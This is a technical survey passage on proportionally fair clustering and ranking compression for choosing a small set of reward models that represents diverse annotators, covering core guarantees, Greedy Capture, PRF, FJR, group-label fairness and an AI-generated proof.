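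If r/s is small, i gains little from moving. If r/s is large, j's limit is close to 2. The worst case for the algorithm occurs when the two limits are equal, r/s = 2 + s/r, which gives r/s = 1 + √2. At least one of the two people therefore improves by no more than this factor, so S cannot block. Kellerhals and Peters note that the argument works for any quota under which Greedy Capture opens at most k centres, including the Droop quota.

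The same steps show that every member of a full-quota group is within r + s + r, and so within 3r, of the centre x. If some available reward model would mispredict no more than 10% of the choices of each of 200 annotators, Greedy Capture gives every one of them a model that mispredicts at most 30%. An error rate of 30% is much better than random guessing, but much worse than the 10% that the available model would have guaranteed them.

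### How close to exact a guarantee can come

Micha and Shah improved the factor to 2 for straight-line (Euclidean) distance, provided a centre may lie anywhere in the space. Their proof uses Apollonius's result that the points at least twice as close to y as to x fill a ball of radius 2d/3, where d is the distance between x and y. Suppose moving from x to y would more than halve the distance for every member of a group. The ball would then contain the whole group, so some member must have been within 2d/3 of x when x captured them. That member is less than half as far from y, so less than d/3 away. The member's distances to x and y would then add up to less than d, which is impossible.

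The ball's middle is not at y, so the developer must be free to place centres anywhere. Finding the smallest ball that holds a given number of people is computationally hard in high dimensions, but Micha and Shah show that an approximate version of the algorithm runs in reasonable time and gives a factor as close to 2 as the developer likes. Alternatively, the developer can allow centres only where people are, which at most doubles an algorithm's factor. For two other common distances, including the one that adds up the differences along each dimension, Greedy Capture does no better than a factor of 2.41. Shares of mismatched comparisons and the Kendall tau distance between rankings are not Euclidean either, so the general bound applies to them.

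Nobody knows whether 2 is the best possible factor in Euclidean space. Micha and Shah's counterexample has six people at the corners of two distant triangles with sides of length 1, and again k = 3. One triangle gets at most one centre. Wherever that centre is placed, the people at two of the triangle's corners can both improve by a factor of at least 2/√3, about 1.15, by choosing a point on the side between them. Micha and Shah suspect that this lower factor is achievable.

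An exact solution always exists if distances run along a tree, a network of branches with no loops. Micha and Shah's algorithm starts at the tips of the branches and works towards the root. Whenever a branch holds n/k people, it opens a centre at the base of that branch and removes the branch. In the simplest case, a single scale, the developer can line people up from left to right and open a centre at every (n/k)th person.

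A clustering in the exact core may still give a minority no centre. The earlier population had 900 people in a bell curve and 100 who share one view far to the right. With k = 2, the quota is 500. Counting from the left puts one centre near the middle of the majority and the other at the thousandth person, who belongs to the minority. Counting from the right also puts one centre near the middle of the majority, but puts the other at the leftmost person. Both clusterings are in the exact core, yet the second gives the minority no centre, however far away they are. K-means would give them one once they are about 3.4 standard deviations away.

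For distances in general, the best possible factor was known for seven years only to lie between 2 and 2.41. In June 2026, Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) raised the lower bound to 2.1508 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*. They first proved that an impossibility result under either quota carries over to the other, which let them search the simplest setting, with a single centre and a strict majority. The table of three people above shows a cycle of three centres in which a majority always wants to move to the next. They used a computer to search for longer cycles with larger gains. The worst factor is exactly 2 with three or four candidates, 2.0775 with five and 2.1019 with six. The 2.1508 bound comes from a cycle of 37 candidates. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a factor below 2.1508 for every population, so Greedy Capture's 2.41 is close to the best possible.

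All these bounds assume that the developer can measure distances. Annotators usually give only comparisons or rankings, which show that a person prefers one candidate to another but not by how much. Kellerhals and Peters prove that a developer who knows only how each person ranks the candidates can still achieve a factor of 2 + √5, about 4.24. Kalayci and colleagues had already shown that no method limited to rankings can do better. Without distances, the general guarantee weakens from a factor of 2.41 to 4.24, but it still does not get worse as the population grows.

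### A proof by ChatGPT

The 37-candidate example works only because people's own locations are not candidate centres. In many applications they should be, for instance when people write statements and the developer selects k of those statements to represent everyone. In August 2026 the same three researchers, Cookson, Deltl and Oh, proved in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* that if every person's location may be a centre, some clustering always achieves a factor of 2, even under the Droop quota, using only people's locations as centres. An earlier example had ruled out any factor below 2, so this bound cannot be improved.

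ChatGPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, generated the proof. The model failed when the researchers first asked for the full result. They then asked about a single centre, which geometers had studied separately, and the model found a short proof that solved a relaxed version of the problem and rounded the answer to one centre. When the researchers gave it this proof and suggested a similar strategy for any k, it found the general argument. The researchers checked the argument and rewrote it for clarity.

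The argument starts with fractional clusterings, which spread a total mass of 1 over the candidates, where a mass of 1/k corresponds to one whole centre. Let δ be the smallest share of the population that any group above the Droop threshold can have. Each person's radius, R, is the smallest distance within which they find a mass of δ. A group with a share w of the population may propose a fractional clustering with total mass w.

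Scarf's theorem (1967) gives a condition under which a game has an outcome that no group can improve on for all its members. Roughly, the condition is that if overlapping groups could each secure something for their members, everyone together could secure at least as much. Whole centres don't meet this condition, as the cycle of three people shows, because the developer can't open half of x and half of y. Fractional clusterings do, because the developer can blend the groups' proposals in proportion without exceeding a total mass of 1. So there is a fractional clustering in which no group can shrink every member's radius by breaking away.

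The second half turns the fractions into whole centres. It draws a ball around each person, using that person's radius R, and goes through the people from the smallest radius to the largest. It opens a centre at a person if their ball overlaps no ball already chosen. The chosen balls don't overlap, each contains a mass of at least δ, and the total mass is 1, so there are at most 1/δ of them. Since δ is more than 1/(k+1), there are at most k centres. If a person is passed over, their ball overlaps the ball of a chosen person whose radius is no larger, so they are within 2R of a centre, where R is their own radius.

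Suppose a group above the Droop threshold could more than halve every member's distance by moving to some candidate c. Each member's current distance is at most 2R, so their distance to c would be less than R. The group could then have placed a mass of δ on c and shrunk every member's radius, which the fractional clustering rules out.

The theorem guarantees that a good clustering exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it. In general, computing the outcome guaranteed by Scarf's theorem belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method, so developers have to rely on Greedy Capture for now. The theorem's condition is also easier to meet with statements than with reward models. A statement that somebody wrote can serve as a centre with no further work, while a reward model that exactly matches one annotator's outlook would have to be trained on that annotator's few dozen comparisons.

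### The conflict with k-means

Chen and colleagues show that, in some populations, satisfying the core can raise the k-means objective without limit. They use the earlier example of six people, in which k-means gives two distant outliers a centre each and makes two pairs share the third, for a total squared distance of 1. Suppose the outliers are 1,000 from each other and from both pairs.

Each pair is a third of the population and meets the quota of two. The shared centre is 0.5 from each pair, and a centre at a pair's own position would cut that distance to zero for both members. This is an improvement by more than any factor, so the k-means solution is outside the α-core for every α. A clustering in the α-core must put a centre on each pair. The best place for the third centre is halfway between the outliers, which makes the total squared distance 2 × 500² = 500,000. Moving the outliers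 farther apart increases the ratio of this total to the k-means total without limit.

In this example the core takes centres away from the smallest groups. Micha and Shah make the same point on a larger scale with another example adapted from Chen and colleagues. A city of 10,000 people and ten distant suburbs of 100 people each share eleven parks. K-means builds one park for the city and one for each suburb. By headcount, the city deserves ten parks and the suburbs together deserve one.

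That seems right for parks, but less obviously right for values. If the ten suburbs are ten distinct minority positions, each held by just under 1% of the population, k-means keeps all of them and the proportional solution merges them into one. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, add that the developer can satisfy the core by putting the shared park in any of the suburbs, so one position could represent the other nine. They study a stricter rule that counts a coalition's total distance and so favours a more central place, but no fixed factor is achievable under it.

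The choice of method therefore depends on how the reward models will be used. If they vote on outputs or take turns in proportion to their weight, it makes sense to allocate them by headcount, and k-means can waste most of its centres on a few distant people. A developer who wants a catalogue of distinct outlooks that users can choose from has more reason to keep the ten small positions and accept that the city gets a single model.

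### Auditing an existing clustering

There are far too many possible coalitions to check one by one, but anyone with the distances can still check a finished clustering quickly, whatever method produced it. For each candidate centre, the check divides each person's distance to their current centre by their distance to the candidate, then sorts the ratios from largest to smallest. With a quota of 200, the 200 people with the most to gain would all improve by at least the 200th ratio. The largest such ratio over all candidates is the smallest α that the clustering satisfies. For 1,000 people and 1,000 candidates, this takes a million divisions. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2025) provides an efficient audit of this kind for citizens' panels, where the centres are the panel members.

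The audit would catch the earlier failure in which two tight groups, each a third of the population, shared a centre while a spread-out group had two. Suppose the members of one tight group all lie within 0.1 of their own average, and the shared centre is 2 away from that average. Each member is then at least 1.9 from the shared centre, so a new centre at the group's average would cut every member's distance by a factor of at least 19. The developer can also use the audit to find which people are poorly served and a position that would suit them, and so see where a new reward model would do most good.

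In the four-position population, however, the audit flags no problem with two centres at A and B, because C and D are below the quota. A developer who cares about smaller groups can run the same test with a lower threshold, and a threshold of 40 people would flag both C and D. No algorithm can guarantee a fix for every group flagged this way, since there could be 25 groups of 40 and only five centres, but the list of flagged groups shows which positions the compression has lost.

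### From a sample to the population

A developer has judgements from a sample of people but wants a guarantee for everyone. Chen and colleagues prove that a guarantee for the sample extends to the population if the sample is uniformly random and large enough. With high probability, if a clustering is in the α-core for the sample, no blocking coalition in the population is larger than (1 + ε)n/k, where ε is a small margin the developer chooses. The required sample size grows with the cube of k and the logarithm of the number of candidate centres, and does not depend on the size of the population.

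The margin is needed because a group that exactly meets the quota in the population will often miss it in the sample. Suppose a group makes up exactly 20% of the population and a developer draws 40 annotators at random, about as many as InstructGPT had. With k = 5 the quota is eight, and the sample will include fewer than eight members of the group about 44% of the time.

The sample must also be large enough for every possible clustering at once, because the developer picks the clustering after seeing the data and might pick one that looks fair only in that sample. Micha and Shah extend the theorem to centres that can lie anywhere in Euclidean space, which allows infinitely many candidates. Their sample size is proportional to k²(tk ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε², where t is the number of dimensions and δ here is the accepted chance of failure. For five centres in ten dimensions, a 10% margin and a 5%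 chance of failure, the expression comes to about 209,000, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Real data may need far fewer people than this worst-case figure, which is well beyond the annotator pools in the preference datasets described earlier.

Random selection matters more than the exact number of annotators. The theorem works because a group's share of a random sample is close to its share of the population. Suppose people who hold position B sign up for annotation work at half the rate of everyone else. A developer who would otherwise have recruited all 1,000 people then recruits 900, of whom 100 hold B. Their share falls from 20% to 11%, below the quota for five centres, and Greedy Capture absorbs them into A. An audit of the 900 annotators would find no blocking coalition, although the 200 people in the population are entitled to a centre. Recruiting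 more annotators through the same channel would reduce sampling error but leave B's share near 11%.

The sample also has to consist of people rather than comparisons. If the developer clusters comparisons, an annotator who supplied 500 counts twenty times as much as one who supplied 25, and a few prolific annotators can fill a quota by themselves.

Weights can correct a biased pool. Cookson and colleagues define the core for people with unequal weights, so a developer could count each annotator at B twice to restore the group's claim. But the developer must first know that people with this outlook are under-recruited and which annotators hold it. A census can show whether the pool is skewed by country, age or sex, but not whether it is skewed by how people want a chatbot to behave. The core therefore removes the need for a list of groups only when the annotators are a random sample.

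## Theory: other definitions of fair clustering and whom they protect

The core entitles every group that meets the quota to one nearby centre, however large the group. Other definitions of fairness give large groups more centres, set a standard for each person, or protect groups that the developer names in advance. The four-position population (700 people at A, 200 at B, 60 at C and 40 at D) shows how these definitions differ when the developer can train five reward models and the quota is 200.

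### Several centres for a large group

*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) begins with a case the core handles badly. Ten thousand people are at 0, a thousand are at 1, and there are eleven centres to place. By headcount, ten centres belong at 0 and one at 1. But one centre at 0 and ten at 1 is also in the core, because everyone already has a centre at distance zero. The core depends only on each person's distance to the nearest centre, which makes sense for parks but not for a citizens' panel, where every extra member is an extra vote. *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space* (2025) calls this a major weakness of such rules.

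The simplest remedy is unanimous proportionality. If at least ℓ quotas of people (rounding the quota up) share one location, the developer must choose the ℓ candidate centres closest to that location.

People rarely agree exactly, so Aziz and colleagues extend the idea to proportionally representative fairness (PRF). If a group contains at least ℓ quotas of people and the largest distance between any two members is y, then at least ℓ of the chosen centres must each lie within y of some member. A tightly packed group has a small y, so its centres must be close. PRF needs no labels, like the core, and is always achievable, which the exact core is not.

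The algorithm that achieves it, SEAR (Spatial Expanding Approval Rule), resembles Greedy Capture but gives each person a budget of 1. When the people inside a growing ball have a combined budget of at least n/k, the algorithm opens a centre there and deducts exactly n/k in total from their budgets. Anyone with budget left can help open another centre. This satisfies PRF because a group of ℓ quotas with only ℓ − 1 centres within y would have spent at most ℓ − 1 quotas. It would still have a full quota left, enough to open another centre before the balls grew past y.

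Suppose the developer has several candidate models at each position. At radius zero, the people at A open three centres and those at B open one, which uses all of B's budget. The unspent budget is 100 at A, 60 at C and 40 at D, which together make exactly one quota. As the radius grows, the fifth centre opens at the first candidate whose ball reaches all three of these positions. If C lies midway between A and D, that candidate is at C, and D gets no centre. If A lies midway between C and D, A gets a fourth centre and neither minority gets one.

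### Proportional weight against coverage

K-means places a centre at each of the four positions and has one left over. PRF rules this out because A is entitled to three centres and would have at most two. If the developer gives A its proportional three of the five models, only two remain for the other three positions, so at least one position goes unrepresented.

Adding models does not always help C and D. Suppose the positions are equally far apart. At k = 7 the quota is 143, so A has a claim to four centres and B to one, which leaves two for C and D. At k = 10 A has a claim to seven and B to two, which again leaves only one for C and D. PRF guarantees C its own centre only from k = 17 and D only from k = 25, the same thresholds as the core. At k = 25, A has a claim to 17 of the models.

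As in the choice between k-means and the core, it matters a lot whether the models vote or users pick one. If the models voted and each position had one model, C and D would have half the votes with a tenth of the people.

The conflict arises because the number of centres determines both which positions appear in the output and how much influence each one has. If one of four models were drawn at random, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the choice of models would determine which positions appear, and the probabilities would determine their influence. PRF has no such weights, so A can gain influence only through additional models.

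### Rules borrowed from committee elections

Kellerhals and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, adapt rules from elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Under justified representation, if a quota of voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve a member of the committee. Under proportional justified representation, if ℓ quotas of voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, the committee must contain at least ℓ candidates whom someone in the group approves.

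To apply these rules to distances, Kellerhals and Peters treat each person as approving every centre within a chosen radius. A clustering satisfies the metric version of a rule, called mJR or mPJR, if it satisfies the original rule at every radius. When the candidates form a fixed list, mPJR is the same as PRF.

The weaker rule, mJR, requires only one centre at A and one at B, which leaves the developer free to place the other three models. Greedy Capture satisfies mJR, and any clustering that satisfies mJR is also within a factor of 2.41 of the core. Kellerhals and Peters consider mJR more sensible when people care only about their nearest centre, because mPJR can require centres that are nobody's first choice, like the second and third models at A.

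They also show that mJR limits violations of the stricter rule from Li and colleagues, which compares a group's total distance before and after a move. If only groups of at least twice the quota may object, no such group can cut its total distance by more than a factor of 4. With five reward models, however, only groups of at least 400 may object, so B loses its protection.

Fully justified representation (FJR) makes it harder for a group to object than the core does. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2026) discuss both in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*. The core only requires each member of an objecting group to end up closer to a centre than that member is now, while FJR requires each to end up closer than anyone in the group is now. In the earlier cycle of three people, persons 1 and 2 were at distances 2 and 4 from centre x and could move to y, at distances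 1 and 2. They can object under the core but not under FJR, because person 2's new distance of 2 is no smaller than person 1's current distance.

When people care only about the nearest centre, FJR and mJR are the same condition, so Greedy Capture satisfies both exactly. Under this condition, one fairly well-served member can block the whole group's claim. Suppose exactly 200 annotators share an outlook, and the current models mispredict 20% of one member's choices and 40% of the others'. A new model would cut these rates to 10% and 25%. Everyone would gain, but FJR gives the group no claim because the new model's highest error rate, 25%, is not below the lowest current rate, 20%. If the group had 201 members, the other 200 could leave that person out and object.

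Checking a finished clustering is harder for PRF than for the core. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can check PRF for a fixed list of candidates unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It proposes a slightly stronger rule that SEAR also satisfies and that a developer with few models can check. For each unused candidate, each radius and each subset of the chosen centres, the check counts the people who are within that radius of the candidate but not of any chosen centre outside the subset. The clustering fails if the subset has j centres and the count reaches j + 1 quotas.

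The k-means solution with two centres at A fails because an unused candidate at A has 700 people at distance zero, which is more than three quotas, and only those two centres are equally close to them. Five models have 32 subsets to check, but 25 models have over 33 million. For larger sets, He and colleagues offer a faster test that uses only the people closest to each unused candidate, though its guarantee is somewhat weaker.

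### A standard for each person

*A Center in Your Neighborhood* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2019) defines a standard that later papers call individual fairness. When n people are grouped into k clusters, each person should have a cluster centre within the smallest circle around them that contains n/k people, including themselves. The definition needs no group labels, but it assumes that a centre can go wherever a person is.

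Sometimes no clustering meets this standard. For example, twelve people might stand at the corners of three squares that are far apart, with four centres and distance measured along the sides. The quota is three, so each person's circle reaches only the two neighbouring corners. At least one square has no more than one centre, so someone there must travel at least twice as far as the standard allows.

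An algorithm can always achieve a factor of 2. It chooses non-overlapping circles from smallest to largest, much as in the second half of ChatGPT's proof, and puts a centre in the middle of each. Every chosen circle contains a full quota, so there are at most k centres.

In the four-position population, everyone at A and B has a radius of zero and needs a centre at their own position. C has 60 people and D has 40, so a circle around anyone at either position must reach A or B before it holds 200 people. The centres already at A and B therefore satisfy the standard for everyone at C and D.

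Jung and colleagues, who had facilities such as hospitals in mind, argue that a rural resident cannot reasonably expect one within a mile. By the same reasoning, people with unusual values should expect a model that fits them badly, which is hard to accept if the purpose of having several models is to serve those people. Despite its name, individual fairness protects much the same groups as the core. Kellerhals and Peters prove that any clustering in the α-core gives everyone a centre within 1 + α times their radius, and that a clustering with an individual-fairness factor of β is in the 2β-core.

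A developer could set the radii directly instead. *Individually Fair Facility Location* (Dabas, Khuller and Maiti, 2026) allows any radius for each person and replaces the fixed k with a penalty for each centre. If everyone's radius is shorter than the gaps between positions, even one person at D is enough to require a centre there. But unless P = NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can keep the objective within a constant factor of its minimum without stretching some radii about threefold. The paper's algorithm keeps the objective to at most 1.725 times the minimum and stretches no radius more than threefold, so D is guaranteed a centre only if the other positions are more than three radii away.

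In tests on real data, the algorithm served over 99.8% of people within their original radius and the rest within 1.5 times that radius. The developer would still have to pay for as many models as the radii require, including any for annotators whose unusual answers are mistakes.

### Clusters without centres

When a developer trains a reward model on a cluster's pooled comparisons, the result for each member depends on who else is in the cluster. Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, study clustering where each person's loss depends on the other members and not on a centre. A group that meets the quota can block a clustering if forming its own cluster would reduce every member's loss by more than a factor of α.

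If people can have any preferences about their companions, no finite α always works. Imagine four people and two clusters, so that any two people meet the quota. The first three each want to be in a pair that excludes the fourth, and any other cluster gives them an infinite loss. Person 1 prefers person 2, person 2 prefers person 3, and person 3 prefers person 1. A preferred partner means a loss of 0 and the other acceptable partner a loss of 1. The possible cases are:

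- If person 4 is alone, the others form a trio, and any two of them can leave it.
- If person 4 is with two or three others, two of those can leave.
- If person 4 is with person 1, then person 3 is paired with person 2 and would rather be with person 1. Persons 3 and 1 can leave together, which cuts one loss from 1 to 0 and the other from infinity to 1. The same argument works if person 4 is with person 2 or 3.

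Each departing pair improves by an infinite factor.

Stronger guarantees are possible when loss is measured by distance. If a person's loss is the distance to the farthest member of their cluster, a version of Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2. Caragiannis and colleagues left open whether an exact solution always exists, and *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* (2025) shows that it sometimes does not. If the loss is the average distance to the other members, which seems closer to training on pooled data, the proven factor is 2n/k − 3. For 1,000 people and five clusters that is 397, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The results for FJR are stronger, since an exact solution exists for any losses and the fast algorithm comes within a factor of 4 for average distance and 2 for maximum distance.

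That algorithm repeatedly finds the tightest ball of 200 unassigned people and makes them a cluster. In the four-position population, it forms three clusters from A and one from B, then puts the last 100 people from A together with everyone from C and D. Half the annotators used to train the fifth reward model therefore hold the majority view. No group of 200 can object, since everyone outside that cluster already has a loss of zero. Four clusters, one for each position, would be better for everyone in the fifth cluster and no worse for anyone else, but neither the core nor FJR requires this.

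Cookson and colleagues also study losses that combine the distance to a centre with the distance to the farthest member, and prove that a clustering in the 3-core always exists. Such losses might suit annotators who care about both how well a model fits them and whose judgements trained it.

### Definitions that need group labels

Much of the work on fair clustering follows *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which requires every cluster to contain a mix of labelled groups. The requirement draws on disparate impact, a US legal doctrine under which a decision rule can discriminate without mentioning a protected trait. If each person has a red or blue label, the balance of a cluster is the ratio of the smaller colour group to the larger, which is 1 when the groups are equal and 0 when only one colour is present. The balance of a clustering is that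 of its least balanced cluster, and the developer sets a minimum. The method first builds small mixed groups, called fairlets, then clusters those. Some people may end up in a cluster whose centre is not the nearest to them.

Suppose red marks the 60 people at C. The highest possible balance is 60/940, about 0.064, and the developer can reach it with fairlets of three people from C and 47 others. Every cluster is then 6% C, so each of the five reward models treats C much as a single model for everyone would. A lower minimum balance allows C to be more concentrated, but any minimum above zero prevents C from having a cluster of its own.

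Balance does no harm if the labels are unrelated to values. If half the people at each position are women, four clusters that match the positions are already balanced by sex. The harm grows as the labels correlate more strongly with values. Chierichetti and colleagues were worried about clusters used in decisions such as home loans, where mixing makes more sense. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026) describes how rapidly the literature on balance has grown, so developers adopting a "fair clustering" method should check which definition it uses.

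Socially fair k-means uses group labels to help groups without requiring clusters to mix them. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, compute the average squared distance to a centre for each labelled group, then minimise the largest of these averages. On US census data, they found that ordinary k-means gave women an average up to 15% higher than men's, and Asian and Pacific Islander people an average up to four times that of white people. Their algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, changes only the step that moves the centres. With two labelled groups, each centre lies on the line between the groups' mean positions in its cluster, and on their test data the two groups' average squared distances came out equal.

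Averaging within each group stops group size from affecting the result. If ninety people are at 0, ten are at 10 and there is one centre, k-means puts it at 1, where the average squared distance is 1 for the majority and 81 for the minority. The socially fair centre is at 5, where both averages are 25. This helps the minority a great deal, but the centre is no longer close to either group. With three centres for the four positions, the rule merges the two closest positions and puts their shared centre halfway between them. If those two are A and B, 900 people share one compromise model while C and D each have their own. *MaxMin-RLHF* applies the same principle of protecting the worst-off group to training the language model.

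This is the strongest protection for a small group, but the developer must already know who belongs to it. Labels for country or sex don't protect C if its members live everywhere and include both sexes. A developer who can label all of C's members could also train a model for them, so the rule is most useful when there are more known groups than models.

| Definition | What it guarantees | Smallest group protected (1,000 people, k = 5) | Labels needed | What it implies for reward models |
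|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | No full quota of people could all get much closer to one other centre | 200 | None | One nearby model for each large group; use spare models for small positions |
| Unanimous proportionality and PRF (mPJR) | Several centres for a group of several quotas | 200 | None | Suits models that vote; can use up the models that small positions need |
| FJR and mJR | No unused centre is closer to everyone in a full quota than any of them is to a chosen centre | 200 | None | Always achievable and leaves models to spare, but one well-served member can cancel a group's claim |
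| Individual fairness | A centre within twice the radius that holds a person's nearest 200 people | 200 | None | Accepts a worse fit for people with rare views |
| Radii set by the developer | A centre within three times each person's chosen radius | 1 | None, but each person needs a radius | Can cover rare positions; the number of models is not fixed |
| FJR without centres | No full quota could form a cluster that suits every member better than the current clusters suit any of them | 200 | None | Suits models trained on pooled data; small positions may share a model with part of the majority |
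| Balance | A minimum mix of labelled groups in every cluster | None; it spreads labelled groups across clusters | Yes | Avoid it when labels track values |
| Socially fair k-means | The lowest possible average cost for the worst-off labelled group | Any labelled group | Yes | Helps known minorities of any size, sometimes with a compromise model that matches nobody |

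## Theory: what survives when many rankings are compressed into a few

The guarantees so far depend on how far each person is from a centre. In October 2026, Halpern and colleagues proposed a distance-free alternative for sets of reward models. Their ranking-compression model turns the rankings of n people into k new rankings, and they study which preferences survive in the right proportion. The model assigns nobody to a cluster and weights every output ranking equally.

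### What a ranking leaves out

A reward function ranks responses, so *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) can apply voting theory to it, with annotators as voters and responses as candidates. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly.

Training also depends on the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with β = 1, shrinking the gap from 2.2 to 0.1 would make the secular reply 1.1 times as likely as the religious one, instead of nine times, without changing their ranking. Halpern and colleagues' work on calibrated rewards shows that order alone decides the result only in the limit where the penalty for drifting from the starting model goes to zero.

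Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly, because it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10. A reward model could therefore rank a minority's favourite response first and still barely change what the language model writes.

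A ranking also covers a fixed list of responses, while a reward model has to score new ones. And some rankings cannot be produced by any reward function of the type the developer uses. Ge and colleagues study linear reward functions, which add up weighted features of a response. If length were the only feature, a linear function could rank replies of 50, 100 and 150 words from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, but it could not put the 100-word reply first.

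### Three meanings of proportional

The quota is again n/k people. Halpern and colleagues define three properties, each of which must hold for every whole number t from 1 to k:

- **Positional proportionality:** if at least t quotas of people place a response among their top ℓ, at least t output rankings do too, for every ℓ.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** if at least t quotas of people prefer one response to another, at least t output rankings do too.
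- **Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC):** if at least t quotas of people have the same set of responses at the top, in any order, at least t output rankings have exactly that set at the top.

Their smallest example has four people, three responses and two output rankings, so the quota is two people. Suppose the responses are replies to the grieving user from earlier. F invokes faith, T says that time heals, and H offers practical help. Two people rank them F T H, one ranks them T H F, and one ranks them H F T. Each pair of output rankings below has only one of the three properties.

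| Output rankings | Property it has | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| F H T and H T F | Positional | Three people prefer T to H, and two have F and T as their top two. Neither output does either. |
| T F H and H F T | Pairwise | Two people put F first. Neither output does. |
| F T H and T F H | PSC | Two people prefer H to F, and the same two have H in their top two. Neither output does either. |

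In the second row, F comes in the middle of both outputs. Every pairwise preference with enough support survives, but half the population has no reward function that puts its favourite reply first. In the third row, the two people who prefer H to F are also half the population, but they disagree about which reply is best, so they have no joint claim under PSC.

The developer can do better here. The rankings F T H and H F T together have all three properties.

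### Why two of the properties are always achievable

Halpern and colleagues prove that there is always an output that satisfies positional proportionality. Their method fills a table with one column for each of the k output rankings and one row for each rank. It starts with the top row and enters each response as often as the rule requires for first place, then adds any more entries required for the top two places, and so on. The entries always fit because the top ℓ places in the n input rankings hold ℓn responses, counting repeats. The rule can therefore require at most ℓn ÷ (n/k) = ℓk entries, which is the number of cells in the first ℓ rows.

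In the example, the rule requires F in first place once and each reply in the top two once. One way to fill the table gives these rows:

| Rank | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | H |
| 2 | T | F |
| 3 | T | H |

The first column contains T twice and the second contains H twice, so neither is a ranking. Swapping the two entries in the bottom row gives F T H and H F T. A swap within a row leaves every response at the same rank, so it preserves the property.

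Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that suitable swaps always exist. By the theorem, each response can be matched to a different row that contains it if every set of s responses appears in at least s rows. Each response appears k times, so s responses fill sk cells. A row has only k cells, so these responses must appear in at least s rows. The algorithm uses one such matching to build the first column, then repeats the step for the remaining columns.

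The proof for PSC treats a ranking as a path that adds one response at a time, so F T H goes from {F} to {F, T} to {F, T, H}. Under the rule, the minimum number of output paths through each set is the number of people whose paths go through it, divided by the quota and rounded down. The proof sends k/n units of flow along each person's path, or half a unit in the example. This adds up to k units and gives every set at least its minimum. The output must consist of whole rankings, and by a standard theorem about networks, if a fractional flow meets whole-number minimums, some whole-number flow does too. That flow splits into k complete paths, which are the output rankings.

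Choosing the paths one at a time can fail. In an example with six people, four responses and three output rankings, reasonable choices for the first two paths leave the last path to cover both {4} and {1, 2, 3}. No path can go through both sets, because a path never drops a response once it has added it. The network method plans all the paths together. Both algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of people and responses.

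But PSC is sensitive to small differences in rankings. Suppose a quota is 200 people and exactly 200 rank the same three responses above all others. If one of them moves a fourth response into third place, the other 199 lose their guarantee for that set.

### Why pairwise proportionality can fail

When four people's rankings are compressed into two, a preference that all four share must appear in both, and a preference that two or three share must appear in at least one. Halpern and colleagues construct a population for which no two rankings meet all these requirements.

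It has 24 responses in four rings of six, labelled here P1 to P6, Q1 to Q6, R1 to R6 and S1 to S6. The requirements within ring P form a loop:

- At least one output must put P1 above P2, at least one must put P3 above P4, and at least one must put P5 above P6.
- Both outputs must put P2 above P3, P4 above P5, and P6 above P1.

The other rings have the same pattern. Both outputs must also put every even-numbered response in P above every odd-numbered one in Q, and likewise for Q and R, R and S, and S and P.

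No ranking can contain a whole loop, because that would put P1 above itself. Suppose the first output put P2 above P1, P4 above P3, and P6 above P5. The second output would then have to contain the reverse of those three preferences, as well as the three that both outputs must contain, and these six form the whole loop. So the first output must put at least one odd-numbered response in P above the next even-numbered one, and it must do the same in Q, R and S.

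Say it puts P1 above P2, Q1 above Q2, R1 above R2, and S1 above S2. With the links between rings, its order is

P1 > P2 > Q1 > Q2 > R1 > R2 > S1 > S2 > P1,

which is impossible. Choosing other pairs does not help, since the links cover every even-numbered response in one ring and every odd-numbered response in the next.

Four consistent people can produce these requirements. The first person's ranking is

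P2 P4 P6, Q6 Q1 Q2 Q3 Q4 Q5, R4 R5 R6 R1 R2 R3, S2 S3 S4 S5 S6 S1, P1 P3 P5.

The second person's ranking is the first person's with P replaced by Q, Q by R, R by S, and S by P. Repeating this shift twice gives the third and fourth people's rankings. All four people hold the preferences that both outputs need, and exactly two hold each of the others. Any two output rankings must therefore lose a preference that at least half the population holds. A larger population does not prevent this, since 250 copies of each person give 1,000 people with the same problem.

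Halpern and colleagues extend the construction to every k of at least 2 and every n of at least k + 2. The problem does not arise below those limits. If n = k + 1, the developer can copy the rankings of any k people, because leaving out one person never takes a preference below its required number of outputs. If k = 1, only unanimous preferences have to survive, and any one person's ranking preserves them. Standard reward modelling can fail to preserve even unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues prove that, in some populations, a linear reward function fitted with the Bradley–Terry model can score one response above another that every annotator prefers.

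The 24-response population is highly contrived. Halpern and colleagues exhaustively searched cases with four people and two outputs and found no failure with up to seven responses. Annotators usually rank only a few responses at a time, as InstructGPT's did, so real comparisons may often avoid the problem, although the search did not cover larger populations or larger values of k.

If the rule is weakened so that a preference needs twice as many supporters to earn each place in the output, the developer can satisfy it without consulting anyone, by filling half the output with any ranking and the other half with its reverse. It is still unknown whether an output can always come within one ranking of every original requirement.

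### Preferences that fit on a line

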